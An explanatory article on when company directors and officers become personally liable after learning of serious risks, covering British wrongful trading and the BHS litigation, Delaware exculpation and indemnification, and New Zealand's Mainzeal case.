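# Personal liability of company officers who carry on after learning of a serious risk

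## When the people who run a company can be made to pay or be punished

Personal liability, in company law, means that an individual director or executive, and not only the company, can be made to pay or be punished. When a company sells a dangerous product or leaves its suppliers unpaid, the company normally pays out of its own funds, and the people who made the decisions do not have to pay out of theirs. Several bodies of law make an exception where someone at the top learned of a serious danger and let the business carry on. These rules developed separately, in insolvency, shareholder suits, product safety, banking and workplace safety, and their details differ considerably. Claimants and legislators have recently tried to extend the idea to executives of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), but Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, found specific judicial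 guidance on the duties of directors and officers in relation to AI "largely absent".

### Why the company usually pays and its managers do not

A company is a legal person, separate from its owners and the people who run it. It holds property, borrows, signs contracts and commits wrongs in its own name, and its debts are its own. Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they paid for their shares. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs a large proportion of big American companies, shareholders do not owe the company's debts unless its charter says they do or their own conduct makes them liable.

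Limited liability protects shareholders, so it does nothing for a director who owns no shares. Directors and officers are usually protected because they act on the company's behalf. A contract they sign binds the company. They owe their duties of care and loyalty (roughly, to be competent and to put the company's interests before their own) to the company, not to its customers, workers or neighbours, so an outsider whom the company injures cannot normally sue them for breaching those duties. The company can sue, but the board ordinarily makes that decision, and boards rarely sue their own members. Shareholders can sometimes bring the claim in the company's name. So can a liquidator, who takes over an insolvent company to sell its assets and pay its creditors.

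Directors can still be personally liable, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024). Kashif and Bushra Ahmed were directors of a clothing company that sold goods under a "Santa Monica Polo Club" logo. The owner of the "Beverly Hills Polo Club" trade marks sued both the company, which has since ceased to exist, and the Ahmeds personally. The Ahmeds argued that a director who works for the company carefully and in good faith cannot share its liability, because the law treats the director's acts as the company's. The court rejected this argument and held that the ordinary rules on wrongful acts apply to directors as they do to anyone else.

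The Ahmeds still won. Liability for trade mark infringement is strict, meaning that nobody has to prove fault, so a company can be liable without knowing that it infringed. But the court held that a person who causes someone else to commit a wrong shares the liability only if he or she knew the essential facts that made the act wrongful, and the trial judge had not found that the Ahmeds knew them.

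### Directors, officers and what can happen to them

A director is a member of the board that governs the company. An officer is a senior executive, such as the chief executive or the finance chief, with a title and duties set by the board or the company's bylaws. Many chief executives are both. Officers run the business daily, so they tend to hear of danger first. Directors may meet only a few times a year and depend on what officers tell them. Under the Delaware Code, a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts is "fully protected" in doing so. The provision does not mention officers acting as officers. Some statutes define either term more broadly to include people who hold real power without the title.

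An individual can face several kinds of consequences. Civil liability means having to pay money, usually as compensation, to whoever wins the lawsuit. In most such suits, the claimant has to show only that the case is more likely true than not. Criminal liability follows a prosecution, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and can mean a fine or prison. A regulator, such as a banking supervisor, may have power to fine an individual without a criminal conviction. Disqualification bars a person from running companies for a period of years. A person can face more than one of these. Under the Insolvency Service's *Part 8 Directors, their duties and powers*, guidance for the British officials who investigate failed companies, a breach of duty that leads to a money claim may also count as misconduct for disqualification. Dominic Chappell, a former owner and director of the failed British store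 chain BHS, went to prison for tax offences and was disqualified for ten years. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, a court reportedly also made a large civil award against him.

### What the person knew

Most of the cases depend on the officer's knowledge, and courts distinguish several degrees of it. For example, a manager runs a small hotel with a gas boiler underneath the bedrooms, and one night carbon monoxide from it poisons a guest.

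If an engineer had tested the boiler that afternoon and told the manager that gas was leaking into the room above, and the manager had rented out the room anyway, the manager would have acted with actual knowledge of the danger.

Suppose instead that the engineer had found no leak but had warned that the flue was badly corroded and could crack at any time. The manager understood the warning but kept the heating on to avoid losing a weekend's takings. This is recklessness, which means knowingly and unreasonably taking a risk. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, defines it fairly strictly. The person must consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and depart grossly from accepted standards, according to the wording reproduced in the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021).

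The manager might instead have left the engineer's report unopened for a month. He would not have known about the risk, but a reasonably diligent hotel manager would have read the report. Under what lawyers call constructive knowledge, the court treats a person as knowing what someone competent in the post would have realised. The nearest equivalent in criminal law is negligence. Norton Rose Fulbright report that the judge in the BHS litigation held directors to a minimum standard of knowledge and skill, even if they were inexperienced, and to a higher standard if they had expert training. A hotel manager who had once worked as a gas fitter would face the higher standard.

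Last, suppose the engineer had wrongly certified the boiler as safe that same morning, and the manager did not know of the danger and had no reason to know. The manager could then be liable only under a rule that imposes liability without knowledge. Legislators impose such rules on companies fairly readily but on individuals much more rarely, though American food and drug law comes close to imposing one on individuals.

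The manager in the first version knew about the leak but may not have known that a guest would be poisoned. The US Supreme Court (2023) explained the standard American scale of mental states in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about threatening messages. On that scale, a person causes a result knowingly only when aware that it is practically certain to follow. Anything less certain is recklessness at most, and the court saw a wide gap between the two. Executives who carry on after a warning nearly always face a probability of harm, so an executive can have read every report and still be, in criminal-law terms, only reckless about it. Liability can therefore depend on whether the statute requires knowledge of the danger or knowledge of the outcome.

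If a business keeps operating for months after a warning, a court may also have to decide the knowledge date, the day from which it holds that the officer knew or should have known of the risk. Losses before that day may fall outside the claim.

### Honest decisions that turn out badly

Companies also exist to take known risks. A drug maker funds trials that will probably fail, and an airline buys aircraft before it has passengers to fill them. If directors had to pay whenever a risk turned out badly, sensible people would refuse to serve or avoid taking risks. Judges are also badly placed to decide which risks were foolish, because they already know the outcome. American courts therefore apply the business judgment rule. If directors decided honestly, on proper information and without a personal stake, the courts presume that the decision was acceptable and do not retry its merits. English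 courts take a similar approach without using the name. They ask what the directors genuinely believed was best for the company, rather than what the court believes.

Delaware directors and officers must gather the material information reasonably available before they decide. Petrin notes that a board that fails to inform itself loses the protection of the business judgment rule. The rule also does not protect self-dealing or deliberate lawbreaking.

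Directors who deceive their colleagues can also be held liable, even if their motive is good. In the UK Supreme Court's *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026), a company had agreed with its investors to work towards a sale by the end of 2019 and had left the process to its chairman, Francesco Costa. He honestly thought that a later sale would bring in more, so he put it off. He kept nearly all his fellow directors out of the process and let them believe that the company was meeting its obligations. Then the pandemic wrecked the business. His lawyers argued that good faith describes what a director thinks. The court held that it also covers how a director acts, so Costa was at fault for hiding his view of the market from the board, even though he held it honestly. The court left in place an order that he buy out a shareholder that had owned about 22% of the company, with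 the shares valued as of the end of 2019.

The business judgment rule is harder to apply when a board never discusses a danger, because there is no decision for a court to respect. American courts developed the duty of oversight largely to deal with such cases. The rule also covers only what directors owe the company and its shareholders, so it does not bind a prosecutor who enforces a safety statute. If a board studies a hazard and votes in good faith to carry on, the rule could protect its members from shareholder claims, but some of them could still face charges.

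### "Reasonable steps" and "every step"

An officer who knew of a danger may still avoid liability by showing what he or she did about it. The more common wording excuses a person who took "reasonable steps", meaning those reasonably expected of someone in that post. British banking rules and New Zealand's workplace-safety law both use versions of this wording.

The other wording comes from the British law on wrongful trading, which covers directors who let a company keep trading after insolvent liquidation or administration has become unavoidable. Under the statutory text quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, such a director must satisfy the court that he or she took "every step with a view to minimising ..." that he or she ought to have taken. Under reasonable-steps rules the burden of proof varies, and under some of them the regulator or prosecutor must prove that the person failed to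 take a reasonable step.

Suppose the hotel manager responds to the corroded flue by closing the room directly above the boiler and booking a repair for Monday, but never buys a carbon monoxide alarm for the room next door. A court applying a reasonable-steps test could find the response good enough as a whole, but under an every-step test the missing alarm alone might defeat the defence. The tests differ less than their wording suggests, because "ought" limits "every" to steps a careful person would have thought of. Still, omitting one sensible step counts for much more under the every-step test. Norton Rose Fulbright call the every-step defence a high bar. Taking professional advice helps a director to meet it, but not if the board then fails to discuss the advice, as the BHS directors did.

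### Three ways to avoid paying

Even a director who loses in court may not have to pay. The Delaware Code lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors and officers from liability for damages to the company or its shareholders for breach of their duties. In practice this covers carelessness, even gross carelessness. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, an improper personal benefit or, for directors, unlawful dividends. Vick's *Cooking Caremark?* describes such clauses as ubiquitous for directors. Officers became eligible only on 1 August 2022, and the clause cannot protect them in suits that the company brings or that shareholders bring in its name, which is the usual form of a claim over a neglected danger. In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* voids any provision that exempts a director from liability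 to the company for negligence or breach of duty.

Under indemnification, a director or officer remains liable but the company pays. When an outsider or a public authority brings the case, the Delaware Code permits the company to cover legal costs, judgments, settlements and even fines, provided that the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was at least not against the company's interests. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. A conviction does not by itself prove that the person failed these tests. If the person still holds office, colleagues on the board who are not involved in the case may decide whether the tests are met. In a suit by the company, it may cover only legal costs, and if the person loses, a court must approve even those. Britain is stricter here as well. A company there may not indemnify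 a director against a criminal fine, a regulator's penalty, or the cost of defending a prosecution that ends in conviction.

Directors' and officers' liability insurance fills many of the gaps in officers' protection. Both jurisdictions allow the company to buy it, and in Delaware the policy may cover liabilities that the company could not lawfully indemnify. The limits on cover come mostly from the contract, which commonly excludes deliberate fraud and illegal profit. If the insurer is a captive, meaning one that the company owns or controls, the Delaware Code requires similar exclusions and adds one for knowing violations of law. These required exclusions apply only once a final judgment in the underlying case has established the wrong, and a case that settles produces no such judgment. Cover can also run out. The BHS directors had a £20 million policy and asked the judge to cap their liability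 at that figure. He refused because a cap would reward directors who bought too little insurance.

These protections are strongest for officers who were merely careless, and they no longer apply to those who knew of the risk and acted in bad faith. A great deal of money therefore depends on whether a court finds that an officer knew, which gives everyone a reason to settle before it rules. How often officers pay out of their own pockets is an empirical question.

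### Four questions to ask of each case

The first thing to establish about any of these laws is which danger triggers the duty, since a director who must act on looming insolvency may have no equivalent duty about a looming accident. The second is what the person had to know, which ranges from actual knowledge to nothing at all, and whether that means knowledge of the hazard or of the harm. The third is which steps would have excused the person, and who has to prove whether they were taken. The last is who pays whom. A wrongful-trading award goes to the insolvent company's creditors, damages in the usual kind of shareholder suit go to the company, and a fine goes to the state or its regulator. An injured hotel guest would receive none of this money.

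## Trading on towards insolvency: British wrongful trading and the collapse of BHS

Section 214 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* lets a court order a director of a failed company to pay towards its debts. Insolvency is the danger that triggers this liability, and the liquidator brings the claim for the benefit of the company's creditors.

Wrongful trading is not unlawful in itself, despite its name. In *Next Generation Holdings Limited & Anor v Alec Finch & Anor*, a Court of Appeal judgment, Snowden (2026) explained that directors do nothing unlawful merely by letting a company trade at a loss or while insolvent, or even by trading on in the circumstances that section 214 describes. But they risk having to contribute to the company's assets if it later goes into insolvent liquidation or administration. The company in that case, an insurance broker, had been insolvent since at least 2014, and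 its directors had taken about £3.5 million of clients' money to keep it going. They were liable for the fraud, but section 214 never applied, because new investors put in enough money for the company to wind down while solvent.

### Fraudulent trading and the gap it left

Until April 1986, a liquidator who wanted to hold directors liable for carrying on too long generally had to prove fraudulent trading, or running the business with intent to defraud creditors. *Wrongful Trading*, an article on the later reform, reports that honest directors escaped liability however reckless the business had been, that courts demanded strict proof of dishonesty, and that many claims with a prospect of recovering money never reached court. The Cork Committee, which reviewed insolvency law for the government and reported in 1982, wanted a civil remedy that did not depend on dishonesty, and Parliament enacted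 a version of it.

Fraudulent trading remains in the Act as section 213 and is also a crime. Anyone who knowingly took part can be liable, not only directors. *In the Matter of Stacks Living Limited* (Greenwood, 2025) sets out how a court decides whether someone was dishonest. The court first establishes what the person actually knew or believed, then applies the standards of ordinary decent people to that state of mind. The person need not have realised that others would call the conduct dishonest.

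The defendant in that case, Balvinder Shergill, ran a furniture shop in Stafford through a succession of companies. They paid the suppliers they needed but paid hardly any business rates, the local tax on commercial premises. Stacks, the first of the two companies in the case, paid £580.28 in its lifetime and owed nearly £43,000 when it failed. Shergill said the council had led him to expect a discount. Greenwood found nothing in the council's records to suggest that anyone there had told him one was available, and concluded that he had never meant to pay. He ordered Shergill to cover the whole loss of both companies, including the cost of liquidating them. Few cases are this clear, and a director who sincerely hopes to save a business is not dishonest.

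### What a liquidator has to prove

Under section 214, a liquidator must show that the director "knew or ought to have concluded" that the company had "no reasonable prospect" of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration. (Administration puts an outside manager in charge, who may try to rescue the business or sell it.) Insolvency alone is not enough. Many start-ups owe more than they own before their first product sells, and closing them all at that stage would help nobody. *Magnum Opus on Wrongful Trading and Misfeasance*, a commentary on the BHS litigation by the barristers Alexander, Stonefrost and Willson, describes the threshold as very high, since failure must have been inevitable. Britain, unlike Australia, has no separate safe harbour for rescue attempts, so directors trying to save a company depend on that threshold for protection.

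Directors need a rational basis for carrying on. The courts reject what they call Micawberism, after the Dickens character who is always sure that something will turn up. The collapse does not have to be close for directors to be liable. The BHS directors argued that a liquidator must show that they should have foreseen failure by a particular date or within a short time, but the judge refused to read any such limit into the Act.

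The words "ought to have concluded" bring in constructive knowledge. The judge applied the two-part standard in subsection (4) to the BHS directors. This standard compares a director with a reasonably diligent person who has both the general knowledge, skill and experience expected of someone doing that job and any greater skill the director actually has. The court assesses each director separately, considering the work the company entrusted to the director, even if the director never did it, and the information a diligent person would have obtained.

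Subsection (3) contains the every-step defence, which the director has to prove. The court asks what steps the director ought to have taken if he or she had known that the company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration. The defence therefore rarely helps a director who never noticed the danger, because he or she is unlikely to have taken those steps.

### Protecting some creditors and not others

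Directors of a failing company tend to pay the people they cannot trade without. *Brooks v Armstrong* (2015) is the usual authority that this is not a defence, because directors who protect only some creditors have not taken "every step". Alexander and colleagues take a similar rule from *Re Ralls Builders* (2016). Directors who traded on to reduce the company's overall shortfall must also show that they meant to minimise the risk to individual creditors. Without insolvency advice they may still succeed, but will find it harder to show that they considered those risks properly.

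Shergill tried the defence too. He had paid £20,687 into the second furniture company, Staffs Furnishing, in 23 instalments, and had paid some suppliers from his own account. Greenwood pointed out that none of this went directly to the council, the main creditor. If anything, paying the suppliers kept the shop open, and the council's losses grew as long as the company occupied the premises.

Shergill's partner, Miranda Smith, was a co-defendant. She had worked for the county council for about 21 years when Shergill persuaded her to become the sole appointed director of Staffs Furnishing in July 2018. She held the post for three months and took no part in the business. Greenwood accepted that she was honest, and the liquidators accepted that she knew practically nothing of the company's affairs. She was still liable, because the most basic enquiry would have shown her that the company had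 no stock of its own, very little money and an annual rates bill of about £29,000, on which it could not pay the first instalment. Her knowledge date was 31 July, two weeks after her appointment, which gave a diligent newcomer time to find this out.

Greenwood considered reducing her contribution because she had been a reluctant director with no real role. He decided this would be unprincipled, since her failure to find anything out was part of the wrong for which she was liable. She had to pay for the period up to her resignation on 19 October.

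### Working out the loss

Courts normally start from the increase in net deficiency. Suppose a chain of bakeries has assets of £400,000 and debts of £1 million on 1 March, when its directors should have seen that failure was inevitable. Its net deficiency is £600,000. It trades until 1 September, when its assets are down to £250,000 and its debts are up to £1.15 million, so its net deficiency is now £900,000. The increase is £300,000, which is normally the most the directors can be ordered to contribute between them.

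They may owe less, because the principles from *Brooks v Armstrong* that Greenwood adopted make the award compensation rather than a penalty, and require more than proof that the loss would not have happened if the company had closed. If £50,000 of the bakeries' loss came from exceptionally bad weather, a court could leave that out and order £250,000. All the creditors share the money, so a flour merchant who gave credit in August gets no priority over one who has been waiting since January.

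Now suppose the chain breaks even from March to September, but pays its old suppliers by running up equal debts to new ones. On 1 September it is still £600,000 short, so the shortfall has not increased, although the new suppliers have lost money they would have kept if the chain had closed in March.

Ralls Builders continued trading from 31 August 2010, the date from which the court measured any loss, until it went into administration on 13 October. Snowden, then a High Court judge, asked whether this had increased the shortfall for unsecured creditors (those with no claim on particular assets). He would not hold the directors liable for losses that insolvency would have caused anyway. Such losses are a particular concern for a construction company, because its customers are hard to deal with once it is insolvent. The liquidator could not prove any increase, and the directors paid nothing.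 A court considers the risk to individual creditors when it applies the every-step defence, but considers the creditors as a whole when it measures loss, so a director can fail the defence and still owe nothing.

The directors in *Brooks v Armstrong* later won an appeal on a point unrelated to the burden of proof. The law firm Howard Kennedy's 2016 note *Wrongful Trading*, which discussed both cases, was subtitled "big bark, small bite". The BHS awards eight years later were far larger, partly because the accountants on both sides agreed on the increase in net deficiency. The liquidators' barrister called this probably unprecedented.

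### BHS and the six dates

In March 2015 Sir Philip Green's retail group sold BHS, which had about 11,000 employees, for £1 to Retail Acquisitions, a company that Dominic Chappell controlled. According to Law Gazette's *Rowley and Wright (the joint liquidators), BHS Group Ltd*, Chappell was a former bankrupt with no retail experience. The chain went into administration on 25 April 2016, with a pension shortfall of £571 million.

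The liquidators sued Chappell and three other directors. Chappell's uncle, Keith Smith, settled for £3.5 million. *Wright v Chappell* (Leech, 2024), a High Court judgment, dealt with the other two: Lennart Henningson, who had a background in corporate finance, and Dominic Chandler, the group's chief in-house lawyer. The court postponed Chappell's own case.

An earlier judge had told the liquidators to specify alternative knowledge dates and the loss that followed from each, so that the directors knew what they had to answer. The liquidators chose six dates.

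| Knowledge date (2015) | What was happening | Increase in net deficiency from that date | Wrongful trading claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Early board meeting on the group's finances | £70.1 million | Failed |
| 6 May | A further credit facility | £103.7 million | Failed |
| 26 June | An expensive short-term loan from a lender called ACE | £133.5 million | Failed |
| 13 July | A plan to turn the business round | £118.5 million | Failed |
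| 26 August | Sale of a property at Atherstone | £58.0 million | Failed |
| 8 September | A one-year secured loan from a lender called Grovepoint | £45.5 million | Succeeded |

The figures go up and down mainly because the value of the pension deficit kept changing. Without the pensions, the increase was £140.1 million from the April date and £76.5 million from the September one. It was smaller from the September date because BHS had been selling its property to fund its losses and had less left to lose by then.

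In April the new directors were relying on what others told them. Green had given assurances about one property sale, and a colleague with property expertise was confident about other sales. Chappell claimed to be negotiating a £120 million facility with the Bank of China. Henningson knew there were no such talks, but the cash forecast did not depend on them. Leech thought it reasonable for Chandler to still trust his colleagues at that stage, and remarked that "directors are not detectives". By 6 May, three weeks later, the position had not worsened enough to make failure inevitable.

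The June date shows how high the threshold is. Insurers would no longer cover suppliers against non-payment by BHS, and 14 potential lenders had failed to provide funding. Leech found that both directors ought to have known that the companies were more likely than not to end in insolvent liquidation or administration. The claim for that date still failed because that outcome was not yet inevitable. The ACE loan bought time to look for longer-term funding, the group still had valuable property to sell, and it was not irrational to hope for good Christmas sales.

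The July plan was mainly meant to persuade lenders, and nobody had asked the directors to use it to decide whether to carry on. In August the group used about £6 million from the Atherstone sale to repay a debt owed by Chappell's company. Leech held that the directors should have realised by then that BHS was bordering on insolvency, but that this payment did not by itself oblige them to call in an insolvency practitioner.

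By 8 September the board had no plausible way left to keep the group going. The group could pay the next quarter's rents only by borrowing from Grovepoint and defaulting on other rent and tax. Barclays would not give it even an overdraft without a guarantee from Green's group. The turnaround plan had expected a £22.1 million surplus from BHS's main London property, which would now probably yield nothing. Leech calculated, as the directors had not, that the ACE and Grovepoint loans together would cost £103 million and bring in £48 million of new money. After that BHS would have nothing left to sell or pledge when the March rents fell due.

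Leech held both men liable because reasonably diligent directors in their posts would have seen that the companies could not be saved. He did not find that either man actually knew this. He believed Chandler, who in his view would have called a board meeting and brought in the lawyers had he understood the danger. He strongly suspected that Henningson did understand it, and found that Henningson had lied to the court about his part in the loan, but did not think this was enough to prove what Henningson had concluded in September 2015.

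### What the professional advice was worth

BHS had paid for a great deal of advice, and none of its advisers had told the board to stop. Leech accepted that legal advice can defeat a wrongful-trading claim if the directors consider it carefully and follow it, but the BHS board had not done so. In a memo on 25 August, a lawyer at the firm Olswang raised what Leech considered all the right questions and told the directors that it was for them to decide whether the companies could survive. The board approved the Grovepoint loan without discussing it. In June it had agreed to the ACE loan the day before the lawyers gave their advice. Leech was not satisfied that Chandler had sought advice on either loan "except as a box-ticking exercise".

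Henningson's lawyers also argued that the accountants Grant Thornton, who had produced weekly cash forecasts and attended board meetings over the summer, would have spoken up if the plan was hopeless. But the board had supplied the assumptions behind the firm's work, and the firm had not agreed to check them. Its representative left the meeting on 1 September before the directors discussed the new loan, and the board stopped using the firm at about that time. In any case, the firm had told the directors in its last forecast that BHS was holding back payments to creditors.

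The directors' last argument was that failure could not have been inevitable in September 2015, because creditors voted six months later for a company voluntary arrangement, a deal in which creditors accept reduced terms. The accountants KPMG had certified that the arrangement had a reasonable prospect of success. Leech answered that the board had not considered such a deal in September, and that Chappell refused to allow one until January. The arrangement also failed for much the same reasons that had made the position hopeless in September, namely that BHS had no lasting source of funds and no solution for its pensions.

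### What each director owed

The net deficiency grew by £45.5 million from 8 September. Credit for Keith Smith's settlement reduced that figure to £42 million. Leech held Chappell responsible for half of the loss, Henningson and Chandler for 15% each, and Keith Smith and the chief executive, Darren Topp, for 10% each. Topp gave evidence but was not a defendant. Leech ordered Henningson and Chandler to contribute £6.5 million each, roughly their 15% shares. Their liability was several, so neither had to cover the other's part. Law Gazette described the award as the largest ever for wrongful trading.

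Chandler had net assets of £467,458 and had earned about £254,000 from BHS in pay and bonuses. Leech had some sympathy for him as an honest man who was out of his depth, and accepted that the order could ruin him. But Leech refused to reduce it, because directors who take risks could then escape liability by having no money. He refused to cap it at the insurance cover for much the same reason.

Both men also owed about £1.7 million for an irrational property purchase. Henningson had to hand over a secret commission of £300,000 from ACE and pay for two other breaches of duty. Alexander and colleagues report that in June 2024 the court entered judgment against Chappell for about £50 million.

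### Creditors' interests before the point of no return

Directors can also become personally liable at an earlier stage. They must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, but the UK Supreme Court held in *BTI v Sequana* (2022) that this duty expands to include creditors' interests as insolvency approaches. The company had paid its parent a €135 million dividend while it was solvent but faced an uncertain bill for river pollution. It went into insolvent administration almost ten years later. The claim failed because a real risk of insolvency at some point in the future was not enough to require the directors to consider creditors' interests.

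In Snowden's summary, a director who realises, or should realise, that the company is insolvent or about to become so must consider the creditors as a body and weigh their interests against the shareholders'. When insolvent liquidation or administration becomes inevitable, the creditors' interests come first. Constructive knowledge is enough, as it is under section 214, but the duty to weigh creditors' interests arises when the company's condition is less desperate. The duty is also less demanding at that stage, and a board that weighs the creditors' interests and reasonably decides to attempt a rescue does not breach it.

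The BHS liquidators relied on this duty in an alternative claim, which they called trading misfeasance. Misfeasance here means a breach of a director's duties for which a liquidator can recover money. The claim succeeded for 26 June, although the probable failure of BHS had not been enough for wrongful trading on that date. Leech held that Chandler and Henningson had both approved the ACE loan without considering the creditors' interests as they should have, and that Henningson had also acted for an improper purpose. He found that BHS would have gone into administration immediately if they had done their duty.

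He left the amount to a second judgment, in August 2024. According to Debevoise's *Multi-Million Pound Personal Liability for Former BHS Directors for Wrongful Trading* (2024), he held Chappell and Henningson jointly and severally liable for more than £110 million, so the liquidators could pursue either for the whole sum. Chandler had settled after the first judgment, according to a legal note on JD Supra. For Henningson, moving the date back by less than eleven weeks and replacing several liability with joint and several liability increased a £6.5 million order about 17-fold.

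Wilberforce Chambers, whose barristers acted for Henningson, objected that such awards let liquidators "by-pass the stringent knowledge test" in section 214. If a director need only have foreseen probable failure, and pays the same measure of loss, liquidators have little reason to prove that failure was inevitable. According to JD Supra, Leech answered that the loss must fall within the scope of the duty the director broke, and that this limits the overlap adequately. The two claims do require different kinds of wrongdoing. A board that had met in June, considered the creditors and reached a reasonable decision to carry on would have had a defence to the misfeasance claim. The BHS board held no formal meeting on the ACE loan and kept no minutes. But the objection has some force on the amount, because the court still held the two men liable for losses from a period when directors could have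 traded without having to contribute under section 214.

The Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in July 2026, in the insurance-broking case. The trial judge had awarded the company its trading losses by analogy with wrongful trading, and Snowden held that this was a mistake. The losses came from an unprofitable business, while the directors' wrong was to take clients' money to cover them, so they had to pay for the shortfall in the client accounts instead. An appeal court might apply the same reasoning to BHS and ask whether the losses after June 2015 came from the directors' breach or from a chain that was already failing. But the BHS directors' breach was the decision to keep the companies trading, which ties it much more closely to the losses. Snowden also noted that nobody in his case had alleged a failure to consider creditors' interests, and he did not mention BHS. There appears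 to have been no appeal ruling in the BHS case by late 2026.

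## Rescue attempts: Mainzeal in New Zealand and the safe harbour in Australia

Probable failure was not enough to make the BHS directors liable for wrongful trading. Directors in New Zealand and Australia can become liable earlier. Since 2017 Australia, unlike New Zealand, has had a safe harbour that protects directors who are pursuing a credible rescue plan.

### Gambling for resurrection

The main economic reason for all these rules is the incentive to gamble for resurrection. Liu (2026), in *Insolvencies have spiked*, notes that the shareholders of a nearly insolvent company have often lost their whole stake already, so the company is in effect taking any further risks with its creditors' money. Directors who own shares or want to keep their jobs may be tempted to take a risk that is unlikely to pay off.

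Suppose a building company has assets of $8 million and debts of $10 million. If it closes today, its creditors receive $8 million (ignoring the cost of liquidation) and its shareholders receive nothing. Its directors are considering a risky contract with a 20% chance of raising the assets to $15 million and an 80% chance of reducing them to $4 million. On average the company would end up with $6.2 million, so the contract is bad. But the shareholders would receive $5 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so on average they would gain $1 million. The creditors would receive $10 million or $4 million, an average of $5.2 million, which is $2.8 million less than if the company closed today.

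If the company had started with assets of $18 million, the same contract would have reduced the shareholders' stake from $8 million to an average of $6.2 million, so they would have wanted the directors to refuse it.

Some rescues are worth attempting. With a 50% chance of success, the contract would leave the insolvent builder with $9.5 million on average, $1.5 million more than closing would. But the creditors would receive only $7 million on average, and they would do better than from closure only if the chance of success were above two-thirds. A law that forbids every gamble at the creditors' expense will therefore prevent some rescues that would, on average, increase the total value of the business.

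### New Zealand's two duties

Under section 135 of New Zealand's Companies Act 1993, directors must not agree to, cause or allow a way of doing business likely to expose creditors to "a substantial risk of serious loss". Under section 136, directors must not agree to the company taking on an obligation unless they believe, on reasonable grounds, that the company will be able to perform it when it falls due.

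The leading judgment on section 135 of New Zealand's Companies Act 1993 is the Supreme Court's *Richard Ciliang Yan v Mainzeal Property and Construction Limited (in Liq)* (2023). The directors' lawyers argued that the section should catch only irrational or reckless conduct, as under the American business judgment rule. The section's heading, "Reckless trading", seemed to help them, but the court treated it as a leftover from an earlier draft of the bill. The court also noted that a parliamentary committee had known of an American text of the rule and that the Act contains no equivalent.

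The court chose a negligence standard over liability without fault, which could make a board liable because its chief executive was secretly committing fraud. A judge first decides objectively whether the way the company traded created the risk, and then whether the directors recognised that risk or would have recognised it with reasonable care. Constructive knowledge is enough, as it is under section 214 in Britain, but in New Zealand it need only be knowledge of a substantial risk.

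Section 136 requires directors to be confident, on reasonable grounds, that the company will honour its obligations, which is more than hope but less than certainty. They can be liable without approving each purchase, because directors who agree to continue trading also agree to the debts that inevitably follow.

### How Mainzeal kept trading

Mainzeal was a large New Zealand builder. Investors represented by Richard Yan took control of its parent company in 1995, and Mainzeal became part of Richina Pacific, a group that invested mainly in China. In 2004 and 2005 Mainzeal lent about NZ$34 million to other Richina Pacific companies that could not repay it. From 2005 until it collapsed in February 2013, Mainzeal was insolvent on its balance sheet. Its debts exceeded the real value of its assets, though it could usually pay its bills.

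Mainzeal's accounts did not show this, because they included the loans at full value. At the end of 2008 it reported net assets of $21.2 million (all figures for Mainzeal are in New Zealand dollars). Without the $39.4 million that related companies owed it, its liabilities exceeded its assets by $18.2 million. It could carry on because its customers paid it sooner than it had to pay its subcontractors. It made operating losses in four of the five years from 2008 to 2012 and also faced growing claims over leaky buildings.

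Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister, chaired the board. The other directors who became liable were Yan, chief executive Peter Gomm, and Clive Tilby, a consultant with construction experience.

### Relying on the group's promises

The directors kept trading because they understood that Yan and the group would support Mainzeal if necessary. Richina Pacific had put this in a letter for the 2008 accounts, but the letter was not legally binding. A group restructuring in 2009 separated Mainzeal from the companies that held substantial assets. Later letters came from a partnership whose only substantial asset was Mainzeal.

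Shipley saw the problem, and in February 2010 she wrote to Yan and his fellow investor John Walker to ask who was responsible for ensuring the New Zealand business was solvent. In August, while the group was taking another $1.2 million out of Mainzeal, Yan assured the directors that the shareholders were "on the hook for everything". Two weeks later Walker told the directors that judging solvency was their own job. In October the group's staff drafted documents that would probably have made the group's support binding, but Yan and Walker chose not to complete them. In November Mainzeal's finance chief wrote to Walker that he found the situation "nothing short of frightening".

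The accountants Ernst & Young warned in a draft report in January 2011 that Mainzeal could not collect the loans on demand. The board implemented none of the report's recommendations. Related companies had repaid $5.3 million on 31 December 2010, the last day of the financial year, and took most of it back soon afterwards, which made the loans look smaller in the accounts.

The Supreme Court of New Zealand agreed with both lower courts that the directors could not reasonably rely on the promises. Nobody could enforce them, and the group had repeatedly arranged its affairs to avoid liability for Mainzeal. Chinese exchange controls made it hard to move money to New Zealand. The group was also least likely to pay when Mainzeal was in serious trouble and most needed the money. Some evidence favoured the directors. Richina Pacific had guaranteed bonds for Mainzeal's building contracts, so it stood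 to lose from a collapse. From May 2012 it also advanced a net $9 million, although the group could still stop its support whenever it liked.

The court thought the directors should have pressed Yan for his best offer in 2010 and, if necessary, threatened to resign or wind the company down. Nobody knows what he would have offered, but the directors could then have made an informed decision. Instead they raised the right questions and carried on without an answer. They took no outside legal advice on solvency or their duties until December 2012.

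Mainzeal collapsed after a dispute over a mortgage. In 2012 the Bank of New Zealand demanded further security, and Yan gave it a second mortgage over a home owned by his family trust. On 22 January 2013 he threatened to end all support unless his wife was released from the mortgage. The group soon offered support again, but by then the bank had seen a letter from Yan withdrawing support, and it suspended further lending. Receivers took over on 6 February. The bank recovered everything it was owed, while unsecured creditors were left about $110 million short.

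### Two measures of loss

All three courts found that the directors had breached section 135 by 31 January 2011, the earliest date the liquidators had put forward, but disagreed on compensation. The High Court awarded $36 million, about a third of the total shortfall. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court held that the right measure in this case was the increase in net deficiency after the breach, which is the usual measure in Britain. The liquidators had not proved any increase, so the directors owed nothing under section 135.

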